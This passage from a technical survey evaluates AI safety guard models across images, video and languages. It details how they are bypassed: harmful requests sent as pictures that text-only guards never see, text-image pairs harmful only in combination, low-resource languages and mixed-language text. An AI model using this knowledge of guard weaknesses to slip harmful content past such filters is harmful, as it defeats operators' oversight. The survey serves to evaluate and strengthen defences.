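Public collections make results repeatable, especially when researchers publish their settings, as Artificial Analysis did with the instructions it gave each guard. Different teams sometimes get the same result. Minko and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.995 for WildGuard on StrongREJECT, and so did Lin and colleagues. Results differ more on ToxicChat, where WildGuard scored 0.651 in Lin and colleagues' test and 0.706 in *Safety Reconstructed*.

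The results for Qwen3Guard on StrongREJECT are much harder to reconcile. Harsh and colleagues dropped half of the collection and found that a smaller version of the guard missed 45% of the remaining items. Lin and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.998 for a larger version, which implies a bypass rate of about 0.4% if all the items were harmful. Both teams counted the "controversial" label as unsafe. The difference in guard size seems unlikely to explain such a gap. The cause may be how the teams formatted the prompts or which items Harsh and colleagues dropped. Other researchers can test these explanations because both the guard and the collection are public.

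Narrow tests are often better at ranking guards than at measuring how much they miss. The bypass rates Harsh and colleagues measured depended heavily on their cut-off for calling a prompt harmful. But the five leading guards ranked in the same order at every cut-off tested, except for a tie for second at the highest.

Even a stable ranking may not hold for other kinds of input. In tests by Lin and colleagues, WildGuard and the larger Qwen3Guard had almost the same average F1 on six text collections (0.810 and 0.814), but on a collection in 12 languages WildGuard scored 0.589 and Qwen3Guard scored 0.877.

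## Image inputs

When a user uploads an image, a text-only guard still returns a verdict, but it bases that verdict only on the accompanying text and so can't detect harmful content in the image. A guard that accepts images can also miss that content, or it can flag so many harmless images that operators won't use it.

### Guards that never receive the image

In August 2026 Zhang and colleagues tested whether guard models cover requests shown in images. They sent each of 100 harmful requests from HarmBench in two versions, once as ordinary text and once as a picture of the same words, with a fixed, harmless sentence as the only text. They didn't disguise the wording in either version, so any change in a guard's verdict had to come from moving the words into the picture.

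WildGuard, which accepts only text, blocked all 100 requests sent as text and none of the same requests sent as images. Llama Guard 3, also text-only, blocked 81 as text and none as images. GuardReasoner-VL, which accepts both text and images, blocked 99 in each format.

The two text guards had a bypass rate of 100% on the image version because they never received the images. The test software removes the image before it calls a text-only guard, which has no way to take one in, so the guards received the same harmless sentence every time. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with 200 harmless requests, half of them chosen because they are easy to mistake for harmful ones, and the text guards blocked none of those either. Since they gave the same verdict on all 300 images without receiving any of them, the bypass rate doesn't show that they are bad at judging pictures.

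Subtracting the false positive rate from unsafe recall separates poor judgement from missing input:

$$D = \text{unsafe recall} - \text{false positive rate}$$

A perfect guard scores 1, and a guard whose verdicts are unrelated to harm scores 0. On text, WildGuard scored 0.87 against the ordinary harmless requests and 0.22 against the easily mistaken ones, which implies that it blocked about 13% of the ordinary requests and 78% of the easily mistaken ones. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.80 and 0.71, respectively. On images, both guards scored exactly 0. Neither retraining them on more text nor changing the threshold would help, because each guard gives every image the same harm score, so any threshold low enough to flag one harmful image would also flag every harmless one.

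The 100% bypass rate applies to requests that are entirely in the image. If a user types a harmful question with a photograph, a text guard may well catch the question from the words alone.

How much harm follows from the missing blocks depends on the main model. Pixtral 12B, an openly available model that accepts images, answers many of these requests when nothing stops it:

| Guard in front of Pixtral | Harmful answers, requests as text | Harmful answers, requests as images |
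|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 60% |
| WildGuard | 0% | 59% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 9% | 61% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 1% | 2% |

WildGuard stopped every harmful answer to text inputs, but when the inputs were images, Pixtral was about as unsafe with either text guard as with no guard.

### The guard's share of the refusals

When the main model is cautious, a system's refusal total can hide the fact that its guard blocks nothing. InternVL3, another model in the experiment, refuses most harmful requests without a guard. When the requests arrived as images, the system refused all 100 with GuardReasoner-VL in front of InternVL3 and 91 with Llama Guard 3 in front. GuardReasoner-VL produced 99 of the 100 refusals, but Llama Guard 3 produced none of the 91. An operator who saw only the totals would think the two guards were almost equally effective.

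Zhang and colleagues could separate the two sources because a blocked request never reaches the main model. The guard returns a fixed refusal message, which the researchers counted by exact match. A judge model then counted the main model's own refusals among the remaining answers. If *G* is the number of guard blocks and *M* is the number of refusals by the main model, the guard's share is

$$\frac{G}{G + M}$$

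They calculated this share for WildGuard in front of two main models, in three settings:

| What WildGuard received | Guard blocks | Main model's refusals | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless sentence, with the request in the image | 0 | All | 0% |
| A disguised text request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

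The 99% figure comes from test software that gives the guard the original wording of each request from the benchmark's records. It can't occur in real use, because an attacker who disguises a request doesn't also send the plain version. Including the original wording cut the system's attack success rate from between 25% and 48% to 1%. A results table would normally describe the two text settings in the same words. The researchers also read the code of four other projects and a widely used benchmark. Some of that code made the same mistake easy, but they found no published figure that the mistake had inflated.

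A guard can have a high share and still prevent little harm. When the requests arrived as plain text, WildGuard's share was 100% with both main models. The guard cut harmful answers from 45% to 0% with Pixtral but only from 5% to 0% with InternVL3, which would have refused nearly all the requests anyway. The share is mainly useful for finding guards that contribute nothing.

### Accepting images and detecting harm in them

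A guard that accepts images can check inputs that a text-only guard cannot, but its bypass rate may still be very high. *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a guard of the same name that accepts text, images, audio and video, and compares it with older guards, including Llama Guard 3 Vision, Meta's guard for conversations that include images. On three collections of images with no accompanying text, Llama Guard 3 Vision labelled every image safe, so its bypass rate was 100%. Its average accuracy was still 64% because most of the images were harmless.

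Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the guard's design, since Meta built it to judge conversations rather than images alone. The way a test presents the image probably also matters. *SingGuard* (2026), a report on another new guard from Ant Group's AI Security Lab, gives Llama Guard 3 Vision an F1 of 0.43 on UnsafeBench, one of the collections where Zhu and colleagues measured zero. It also reports that the guard's F1 was 0.83 on pornography but 0.0025 on images of weapons. An operator who tested the guard only on pornography would greatly overestimate how well it detects weapons.

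A guard that catches harmful words in an image can still miss harm in what the image shows. GuardReasoner-VL blocked 99 of the 100 requests in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, where the harm was written out in the image. *SingGuard* reports an F1 of 0.63 for the same guard on VLSBench, a collection that pairs unsafe images with harmless text. Every item in VLSBench is unsafe, so precision is 1 and this F1 implies a recall of 0.46, or a bypass rate of about 54%. For Llama Guard 4, a later Meta guard that also accepts images, the reported F1 of 0.116 implies a bypass rate of 94%.

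VLSBench uses harmless text because, as Zhang and colleagues note, earlier researchers found that the text in many image tests also describes the danger in the picture. A guard can then reach the right verdict from the text alone, so its score is weak evidence of how it will handle a photograph that comes with an innocent question.

### Harm that exists only in the combination

Sometimes neither the text nor the image is harmful, but the two together are. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I want to fly" and attaches a photograph of a person standing on a rooftop. The combination may point to suicide. If the photograph showed an airport, the same sentence would be harmless.

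To solve this, the guard has to judge the text and image together. Suppose an operator runs one classifier on the text and another on the image, and blocks the input if either one flags it. Even if both classifiers are perfect, the rooftop example gets through, because each part is safe on its own. A text classifier strict enough to flag "I want to fly" would also block the user with the airport photograph.

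*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 systems on about 184,000 items of text, images, audio and video from 37 public collections, 78% of them unsafe. Seven of the systems are general-purpose models prompted for a safety verdict. The other eight are dedicated guards, three of which the researchers trained themselves.

One of the 37 collections, SIUO, supplies 150 pairs of a text and an image that are each safe alone but unsafe together. On average, the systems caught 39% of them, which is a bypass rate of 61%. GuardReasoner-Omni-7B, which writes out its reasoning, caught 73%, while the larger version of OmniGuard caught 8% and the smaller one 5%. With 150 items, each system's figure has a margin of error of up to 8 percentage points either way, which is too small to explain gaps this large.

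By comparison, the average F1 on five English text collections was between 0.65 and 0.91. F1 and recall aren't directly comparable, but OmniGuard-7B had an F1 of at least 0.70 on all five, and an operator would have had no reason to expect the 8% recall from those scores.

Larger tests of combined harm are becoming available. *SingGuard* includes a benchmark of 13,677 image-text pairs, each labeled by whether the harm is in the image, the text, both, or only the combination. Researchers can use those labels to calculate a separate bypass rate for each case.

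### Blank images and harmless pairs

A guard can catch many harmful pairs simply by flagging most inputs that contain an image. Wang and colleagues included two tests for this.

The blank-image test used 7,281 harmful items from VLSBench and another collection, MM-SafetyBench, and replaced each picture with a blank one of the same size. Every item then counts as safe, on the assumption that nothing harmful remains. The systems still flagged 26% of the items on average. Six of the 15 systems flagged almost none, so the average comes from a minority with very high rates.

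The other test keeps real, harmless pictures and changes the words. The researchers took 2,374 items from a general test of image understanding and replaced the ordinary questions with harmless instructions phrased like known attacks. The average false positive rate was 17% with the ordinary questions and 46% with the new instructions, so the phrasing alone accounts for a large part of the false positives. For one guard that the researchers had trained themselves, the rate rose from almost zero to 83%.

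In the table below, the figures for real images combine the two collections in proportion to their size.

| System | SIUO pairs caught | Harmful items flagged, real image | Same items flagged, blank image | Harmless pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 73% | 95% | 0% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 87% | 0% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 69% | 91% | 99% | 79% |
| MultiGuard | 51% | 83% | 79% | 84% |
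| OmniGuard-7B | 8% | 46% | 0% | 3% |
| Average of all 15 | 39% | 66% | 26% | 46% |

Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a small general-purpose model, flagged the blank versions more often than the originals. Its 9% bypass rate on the originals is among the lowest in the benchmark, but it has almost nothing to do with what the pictures show. MultiGuard's result is nearly as bad, although Wang and colleagues tested their own reconstruction of that guard, which may not match the original.

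GuardReasoner-Omni-7B is harder to assess because it caught more SIUO pairs than any other system but also flagged 74% of the harmless pairs. It does respond to the picture, since it never flagged a blank image. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught almost as many SIUO pairs with half the false alarms, so it's probably the better guard of the two. OmniGuard-7B rarely raised a false alarm, but it missed more than half of the harmful items with real images and nearly all the SIUO pairs.

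Across all 15 systems, the share of SIUO pairs caught correlates at about 0.5 with the share of harmless pairs flagged. The sample is small, but this suggests that some of the systems' apparent ability to detect combined harm is a general tendency to flag text that comes with an image. The harmless items in an image test should therefore include pictures paired with text worded in the same style as the harmful items.

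Training a guard on safety data doesn't necessarily remove the problem. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni-30B, a general-purpose model, to act as a guard, the share of SIUO pairs it caught rose from 37% to 49%. But its false alarm rate also rose, from 19% to 49% on blank images and from 25% to 47% on harmless pairs. The training data included harmless images, but apparently too few of the right kind.

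### Text scores don't predict image scores

An operator who has a guard's bypass rate on text might hope that the rate on images is similar, or at least that the better guard on text will also be better on images. Wang and colleagues tested this most directly with two collections that present requests in parallel forms, so that the content stays largely the same while the type of input changes. The figures are recall on unsafe items:

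| System | Text | Image alone | Text with image | Video alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGuard-7B | 86% | 93% | 44% | 26% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 87% | 97% | 98% | 8% |
| Average of all systems tested | 86% | 89% | 83% | 42% |

When requests change from text alone to text with an image, OmniGuard-7B's bypass rate rises from 14% to 56%, while GuardReasoner-Omni-7B's falls from 13% to 2%. The average bypass rate only rises from 14% to 17%, so someone who looked only at the average could conclude that images make little difference. OmniGuard-7B's failure on the combination is more surprising because it does well on text alone and on images alone.

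Both guards started from the same general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, so the 54-point gap must come mostly from how their developers trained them. Part of the gap is probably due to GuardReasoner-Omni-7B flagging inputs more readily, since it flagged 74% of harmless pairs and OmniGuard-7B flagged 3%. The parallel collections contain only unsafe items, so they can't show how much of the gap reflects a better ability to distinguish unsafe items from harmless ones.

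The test instructions may also have put OmniGuard at a disadvantage, because Zhu and colleagues trained it with one fixed instruction, while Wang and colleagues tested all the systems with their own. But a mismatch should have lowered its scores on text as well, and its F1 on the WildGuard test set was 0.89, higher than the 0.79 Zhu and colleagues had reported. On VLGuard, a collection of images, its F1 was 0.58, compared with the 0.79 they had reported. Some of these differences come from the test items, because Wang and colleagues relabelled part of their data and showed the guard the text accompanying the images, whereas Zhu and colleagues had used only the images.

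The ranking of systems can also change with the type of input. *SingGuard* tests several systems on nine collections of text requests, eight that combine images with text, and six of images alone. GuardReasoner-VL beat Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger general-purpose model, on text (an average F1 of 0.84 against 0.81) and on images alone (0.86 against 0.80), but lost on images with text (0.65 against 0.82). Differences in difficulty between the collections could explain a drop in one system's score from text to images, but they can't explain a reversal in ranking, because both systems judged the same items each time.

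Some evidence points in the other direction. Zhu and colleagues trained versions of OmniGuard with one type of input left out and tested them on the missing type. The average F1 on images was 76.8 for the version trained without them, compared with 78.3 for versions trained with them. A guard can evidently apply much of what it learns about harm from text, audio and video to images, provided that the underlying model already handles images. But this finding is about training and does not remove the need to test each type of input, since OmniGuard's recall fell from 86% to 44% when text and images came together.

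Guard models do even worse on video, with an average bypass rate of 58% on video alone. GuardReasoner-Omni-7B missed 92% of unsafe videos, compared with 2% of unsafe text-and-image requests. Two systems, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and MultiGuard, caught at least 98% of unsafe videos, but they also flagged about half of all blank videos.

### Captions and extracted text

An operator with a good text guard may object that image inputs don't require a new guard, because another program could turn each image into text for the existing guard to check. That program might extract any words in the picture, or a vision model might describe the scene in a caption.

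Text extraction keeps only the words in an image. It would work well on a tenant's photograph of a letter, and it should recover most of what the text guards missed in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, since the harm there was in legible words. A photograph of a person on a rooftop contains no words, so the guard would receive an empty text and again give the same verdict on every such image.

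A caption preserves only what the vision model mentions. If a user sends "I want to fly" with a photograph, the caption "A person standing on the edge of a rooftop" gives a guard the context it needs to interpret the message. "A city skyline at sunset" could describe the same photograph but leaves that context out. The risk of losing relevant details is greatest when the captioning model doesn't receive the user's message, because it has no basis for selecting them. Hateful memes are difficult for a similar reason. According to *SingGuard*, a guard has to combine the words, the picture and knowledge of the group concerned. A caption may describe the picture without including the words, and text extraction omits the picture.

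If *c* is the share of harmful images whose captions include the harmful part, *r*₁ is the text guard's recall on those captions and *r*₀ is its recall on the others, the recall of the whole arrangement is

$$c\,r_1 + (1 - c)\,r_0$$

As a hypothetical example, suppose the captions preserve the harm in 80% of cases (*c* = 0.8), and the guard flags 90% of those captions and 5% of the others. Its recall is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73, so a guard with a 10% bypass rate on text would have a 27% bypass rate on images. An operator would need to measure *c* with the actual captioning model.

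Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GuardTrace-VL*, provide the best available evidence on captions. They built a small guard for models that write out their reasoning before answering. The guard reads the user's question and image, the reasoning and the answer, and gives one verdict on all of them. To test whether the guard needed the image, they had a vision model caption each picture and gave the captions, with the rest of the text, to three text-only guards. The strongest of these was ReasoningShield, a guard designed to check written reasoning.

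The results on one of their four tests, 500 items with images from known attacks, were as follows:

| Guard | What it received in place of or as the image | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GuardTrace-VL | Image | 92.4 |
| ReasoningShield | Caption | 88.9 |
| GPT-5, asked for a verdict | Image | 87.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Image | 81.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Image | 76.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Image | 76.0 |

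Xiang and colleagues conclude that captions can't fully convey the visual signs of danger. This is probably true, but their experiment supports it only weakly. GuardTrace-VL and ReasoningShield differ in training as well as input, and Xiang and colleagues trained GuardTrace-VL on data they had built and labelled in much the same way as the test. A cleaner experiment would run one guard twice on the same items, once with the images and once with the captions.

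A text-only guard given captions did 8 to 13 points better than three ready-made guards that received the images themselves. An operator choosing among the guards available at the time would have done better with the text-only guard and captions.

That advantage may not hold for a guard that checks the user's input before the main model responds, because it has only the caption and the question. In this test the guards also received the main model's reasoning and answer, which often describe the picture and may have mentioned a dangerous object that the caption left out. ReasoningShield was also the only ready-made guard in the table designed for written reasoning, so its lead may owe as much to that as to the captions.

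Captioning also requires the operator to run a vision model on every image before the text guard can start, and that vision model could give a safety verdict itself. Xiang and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-8B to write their captions. In the tests that combine images with text, *SingGuard* reports an average F1 of 0.65 for Qwen3-VL-8B used directly as a guard, the same as for the dedicated guard GuardReasoner-VL.

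### Labels for image tests

Captions can affect a test even when every guard in it receives the images. Wang and colleagues labeled some items using a written statement of what was harmful. Where the original collection didn't supply one, they had a vision model caption the image and four language models vote on the label based on that caption. People then corrected the items on which the models disagreed. Because all four models read the same caption, they could agree that an item was safe if the caption left out the dangerous detail, and no one would have a reason to check it. The test would then record a false alarm for a guard that spotted the danger in the image, and a correct verdict for a guard that worked from a similar caption.

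The label also depends on what the guard is meant to judge. A news photograph of a weapon may be acceptable in itself, a request about it may be harmful, and the answer may be a refusal. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore labels the image, the request and the response separately. For requests and responses, the researchers used the verdicts of three existing guards, one of which accepts only text. The guards disagreed so often that the researchers replaced the usual safe and unsafe labels with five levels of risk. When three people compared pairs of items from neighbouring levels, they agreed with the scale's order for only 62% of pairs, called 22% ties and reversed the rest.

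The same researchers asked two AI models to label each image and discarded every image on which the models disagreed. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also removes the difficult images, so a guard's bypass rate is probably lower on this set than on the images users upload.

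## Guard performance in other languages

Two guards can have the same score in English and very different scores in Japanese. In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) tested NVIDIA's English-trained Nemotron guard and PolyGuard-Qwen, which was trained on 17 languages. Both had an F1 of 86.3 (out of 100) on English requests. On Japanese requests, PolyGuard-Qwen scored 85.1 and the Nemotron guard 50.0.

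The researchers, who work at NVIDIA, started from an English collection of safe and unsafe conversations. An AI model picked out the items tied to a particular culture, and another rewrote them for each target culture by changing details such as names, places and festivals. Google's translation service then put everything into Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Thai. The team trained its own guard, also called CultureGuard here, on most of the data and kept 17,676 items for testing, or about 2,000 per language. These are the F1 scores on requests, with five of the nine languages shown separately:

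| Guard | Average of nine | English | Arabic | Hindi | Japanese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, English-trained | 63.9 | 86.3 | 56.5 | 59.0 | 50.0 | 58.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 67.5 | 71.6 | 65.5 | 64.6 | 70.9 | 65.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71.8 | 77.4 | 70.0 | 70.9 | 70.6 | 68.0 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, reasoning off | 75.4 | 85.2 | 72.6 | 70.1 | 77.8 | 46.3 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 84.9 | 86.3 | 84.5 | 82.1 | 85.1 | 83.5 |
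| CultureGuard | 85.2 | 86.5 | 84.8 | 84.1 | 85.4 | 84.1 |

CultureGuard's developers built the test on which it narrowly leads, so that lead is weak evidence that it's the better guard. On PolyGuardPrompts, which PolyGuard's developers built, PolyGuard-Qwen leads CultureGuard 84.7 to 79.3. The Nemotron guard's weakness outside English shows up on both tests, so it's much better established than the ranking of the top two.

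Joshi and colleagues also published recall, and therefore bypass rates, for a collection of harmful requests called MultiJail. The Nemotron guard's bypass rate on MultiJail was 8% in English, 45% in Chinese, 54% in Thai and 57% in Arabic. CultureGuard's was between 4% and 11% in all four languages.

### Averages that hide a weak language

Suppose a guard catches 88% of harmful requests in six languages, 89% in three and 55% in the tenth. Its average recall is

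$$\frac{6 \times 88 + 3 \times 89 + 55}{10} = 85$$

The developer can truthfully report an average bypass rate of 15%, although the rate in the tenth language is 45%. The average counts every language equally, whatever its share of a product's traffic. The product's bypass rate would be 25% if 40% of harmful requests were in the tenth language, and 12% if only 1% were.

Granite Guardian's average of 75.4 looks respectable beside those of the Llama Guards, but its Thai score is the lowest in the table. Switching on the guard's written reasoning raised its Thai score by nearly 14 points, to 60.0, and lowered its English score by one point. The average rose by only 1.4 points, so an operator with Thai customers, judging by the average, could easily have ignored the setting.

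A threshold chosen on pooled data can have the same problem. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026), a paper on general text classifiers that pass uncertain cases to people, recommends calibrating the threshold and reporting results separately for each language. The system then has to identify the language of each text, which is less reliable for languages with little data. A separate threshold can help a guard whose scores run too high or too low in one language, but not one that gives harmful and harmless texts in that language much the same scores.

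### Little data, and transfer from other languages

Few collections of labelled harmful and harmless text exist outside the major languages, so developers usually translate English ones. *HaloGuard 1.0*, whose training data covers 46 languages, describes failures in this process. Some AI models refused to translate harmful requests and wrote the refusal in the target language. One Swahili refusal got past a filter that looked for English phrases and was labelled harmless. Another model's Yoruba output was full of repeated words.

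Astroware AI used a second model to check that each translation kept the harmful intent. In a trial with Amharic, the checker rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review found accurate, so the company switched it off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. Data can therefore be checked least thoroughly in the languages where it is scarcest.

Transfer between languages can partly make up for this. A multilingual language model learns from ordinary text in many languages before it learns to judge safety, and it tends to represent sentences with similar meanings in similar ways. A guard trained to recognise threats in Hindi may therefore also recognise them in Marathi.

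Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, built a small guard based on this idea. They translated a set of harmful requests into 100 languages, averaged an existing model's internal representations for each language, and sorted the languages into eight clusters. They trained the guard on 13 languages spread across the clusters, then tested it on 11 others. The larger version's F1, averaged over six collections, was 86.3 in English and ranged from 82.6 in Icelandic to 86.3 in Javanese.

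Training on related languages helped most. On six Indic languages, a version trained only on Hindi averaged 86.3 and one trained only on Chinese averaged 82.7. For Sindhi, training on Hindi worked about as well as training on Sindhi itself (86.1 against 85.6). Joshi and colleagues also found that more variety in the training languages helped up to a point. Going from two languages to four raised their guard's average over 17 languages from 79.1 to 84.3, but going from four to twelve added only one more point.

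These results are encouraging, but Bansal and Mishra give separate results for only a small share of the 100 languages they say their guard supports. They also used machine-translated test items, which may differ from what people write.

Transfer works less well when the tokenizer breaks words into many pieces. Bansal and Mishra attribute the weak Icelandic result to this, since Icelandic words take many forms and the model has to derive their meaning from fragments. Results were better for Galician and Slovenian, which also use the Latin script. Splitting also uses up more of the guard's input limit. A message that took 500 tokens in English and 1,500 in another language would exceed the 1,200-token maximum for HaloGuard's training inputs.

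### When the script itself looks unsafe

An early version of HaloGuard gave a near-certain unsafe score to the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". Its developers had translated only the harmful half of the English training data, so the guard had learned to treat a non-Latin script as a sign of harm. They then translated harmful requests together with matched harmless ones, which reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The smaller released version had these results:

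| Languages | Bypass rate | False positive rate | Recall minus false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.3% | 22.1% | 0.78 |
| European languages and Hebrew | 1.0% | 16.2% | 0.83 |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 1.4% | 22.5% | 0.76 |
| Arabic script | 2.0% | 22.9% | 0.75 |
| Indic | 5.8% | 68.5% | 0.26 |
| Southeast Asian | 8.7% | 62.7% | 0.29 |
| Reported average | 1.9% | 23.9% | 0.74 |

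The guard's low bypass rate in Indic languages is misleading on its own, because the guard also flags more than two thirds of harmless Indic requests, which few operators could accept. The larger version still flags 61% of them.

The Indic and Southeast Asian rows may represent only one language each. The reported averages match those obtained by weighting each row by the number of languages it covers in PolyGuardPrompts, which includes ten European languages but only one Indic language, Hindi, and one Southeast Asian language, Thai. If the figures come from PolyGuardPrompts, they don't measure performance in Tamil, Bengali or Vietnamese.

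The cause of the false alarms in these two groups is still unclear. Astroware AI attributes them to the groups having the smallest shares of harmful examples in the training data, at 28.7% and 30.1%. But its own figures show smaller shares for the East Asian languages (25.4%), the European group (26.7%) and the Arabic-script languages (27.7%), where the guard raised far fewer false alarms.

The smaller version of Bansal and Mishra's guard may behave the same way. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, its F1 rose from 80.9 in English to 91.5 in Javanese. On a collection that also contains harmless items, its F1 fell from 84.2 to 80.2. A guard would produce this pattern if it flagged Javanese text more readily, whether or not the text was harmful, although differences introduced by translation could contribute.

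Many multilingual tests can't show whether a guard wrongly flags harmless text. Joshi and colleagues' F1 and recall figures for MultiJail, XSafety and Aya Red-teaming imply a precision of exactly 100% in every language except English. This is probably because the versions in those languages contain no harmless items, in which case a guard that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

The choice of measure can also conceal false alarms. *IndicGuard* (2026), which tests guards in English and ten South Asian languages, reports "weighted recall", an average of the recall for safe and unsafe items. If class *c* has *n<sub>c</sub>* items, of which the guard labels *t<sub>c</sub>* correctly, and the test has *N* items in all, then

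$$\text{weighted recall} = \sum_c \frac{n_c}{N} \times \frac{t_c}{n_c} = \frac{\sum_c t_c}{N} = \text{accuracy}$$

Weighted recall is equal to accuracy, so subtracting it from 100% doesn't give a bypass rate. *BabelSafe* (2026) more usefully reports unsafe recall and the false positive rate separately in its comparison with 11 multilingual guards.

### African and Southeast Asian tests

Guards trained on several languages can still fail in languages outside that set. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight guards in ten African languages. Health workers, teachers, lawyers and other experts in African countries wrote the initial questions in English. For each question, GPT-5 wrote a policy of five to eight rules, and other AI models wrote one conversation in which the assistant followed the rules and one in which it broke them. Google Translate then produced the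 African-language versions, so the tests cover local concerns but weren't worded by native speakers.

The guards had to decide whether the assistant had broken the policy. The F1 scores for six of them were:

| Guard | All in English | African-language conversation, English policy | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, larger | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
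| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3Guard | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |

The last four guards use their own fixed categories, so their scores are low partly because those categories don't match the policies, and would be low in any language. Comparing scores within a row mostly avoids this problem. Qwen3Guard's score fell by more than half when only the conversation changed language, although it had done well on a 12-language collection in Lin and colleagues' tests. About half of the conversations break the policy, so a guard that flagged every conversation would score roughly 67, the same as CultureGuard when everything is in an African language.

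Both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard did better with the policy in English than with a translated one, by 7 points for the smaller version and 30 for the larger. An operator could leave the policy in English at no extra cost, but should test this first, because DynaGuard, another guard that reads a supplied policy, did better with the translation.

Error rates also varied widely among the ten languages. When everything was in the African language, the models misjudged 24% of conversations in Swahili, 32% in Zulu, 42% in Luganda and 44% in Nyanja. The Nyanja figure is rough because the test had only 39 conversations in that language.

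A guard that understands a language can still miss harm that depends on local knowledge. In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) describe a leading guard that let through a request assuming all Indonesians are Muslim. To train their own guards, they had AI models write about 870,000 examples per language on Southeast Asian food, festivals, politics and other topics. Native speakers checked a sample and rated about 8% of it poor in both writing and labelling. Most of the poor items were in Burmese.

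The researchers tested the guards on cultural material from their earlier Southeast Asian benchmark, measuring the area under the precision-recall curve. Their largest guard scored 79.5 on requests and 75.2 on answers. Google's ShieldGemma, the older guard that did best on requests, scored 75.1 on those and 55.2 on answers. The new guard's scores differed by less than one point between Southeast Asian languages, so most of its remaining errors probably come from the difficulty of the cultural material.

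### Mixed languages and dialects

People who speak two languages often use both in one sentence, as in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. A guard's scores in Hindi and in English don't establish how well it will handle the mixture. Bansal and Mishra tested guards on CSRT, a collection of requests that switch between languages. Their smaller guard had an F1 of 93.2, compared with 90.6 for PolyGuard-Qwen, 76.9 for Llama Guard 3 and 53.1 for DuoGuard, a small guard that supports 29 languages.

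If CSRT contains only harmful requests, as collections of this type usually do, those scores correspond to bypass rates of 13%, 17%, 38% and 64%. In that case, they wouldn't measure how often the guards flag harmless mixed-language messages, which matters more to most bilingual users.

Each translated item in HaloGuard's training data is in a single language, and Astroware AI acknowledges that the guard only partly covers text that mixes languages. Mixed text is also harder to label. Tasawong and colleagues found that some of their Burmese examples switched into Thai or English, which led to wrong labels.

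Dialects have received even less attention. Neither *CultureGuard* nor *HaloGuard 1.0* gives a separate score for any Arabic dialect. HaloGuard's Arabic training data is in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, and its instructions for Hindi required Devanagari script rather than Latin letters. Astroware AI found that AI translators tend to turn slang into clean, formal prose unless told otherwise. A good score on formal text is weak evidence that a guard will correctly classify a casual message in Egyptian Arabic.

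### Translating into English first

An operator could instead translate every message into English and give the translation to an English guard. X-Guard, a multilingual guard by Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), takes this approach. Translation lets the operator use the strongest English guards with a single policy, and it prevents the guard from flagging a message as harmful just because its script is unfamiliar.

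Bansal and Mishra provide some evidence that translating text into English first helps guards. On IndicSafe, a collection with safety labels that reflect Indian cultural norms, the two versions of their multilingual guard had F1 scores of 80.5 and 81.8 on the original text and 83.7 and 84.9 on an English translation. WalledGuard, which supports only English, scored 88.1 on the translation, so an operator would have done better translating the text and using WalledGuard than using the multilingual guard on the original. Bansal and Mishra reported only F1, so the effect on the bypass rate is unknown.

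Translation also adds errors. The translator can soften a request, lose a local reference or refuse the text. When Astroware AI prepared HaloGuard's data, it typically lost 5% to 20% of the harmful items in each language to refusals. Joshi and colleagues chose Google's service partly because it doesn't refuse harmful text. Bansal and Mishra criticise X-Guard for depending on inaccurate translations. Translations are likely to be least accurate in the languages where multilingual guards also struggle. When Abdullahi and colleagues translated their policies from English, an automatic quality score averaged 93 out of 100 for Swahili, 43 for Igbo and zero for Tumbuka, which they dropped. Translation into English may be more accurate, but an operator would have to check.

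The earlier calculation for image captions also applies to translation. Suppose a translator preserves the harm in 90% of harmful messages, and an English guard catches 95% of those and 5% of the harmful messages whose harm is lost. The combined recall is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86, so 14% of harmful messages get through. In the invented ten-language example, translation would lower the weak language's bypass rate from 45% to 14%, but would raise the rate in the other nine languages slightly, from 11% or 12% to 14%.

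## Whether a translated test measures the same thing

"Where can I buy chewing gum to sell at the school fair?" is an ordinary question in Canada. In Singapore, which bans the sale of most chewing gum, the person asking it is planning something illegal. English is an official language in both countries, so the correct label can change without any translation. A researcher who translates the question into Malay and keeps the label "safe" assumes that the label is correct in every country where people speak Malay.

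Items in a multilingual test can be translated, adapted or native. A translated item has the same content as the English original. An adapted item also replaces names, places, laws and customs with local equivalents, which researchers often call transcreation. A native item is written in the target language from the start. For Singapore, an adapted version of the gum question might ask about boiled sweets, while a native item would be a question typed by a parent there.

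Translated items best isolate the effect of language, because nothing else should change, but they may cover things that local users never ask about. Items written originally in the local language are closer to real use, but they usually have no English counterpart, so a low score could come from the language or the subject. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, a review of 37 benchmarks, found that they repeatedly rely on translated English prompts.

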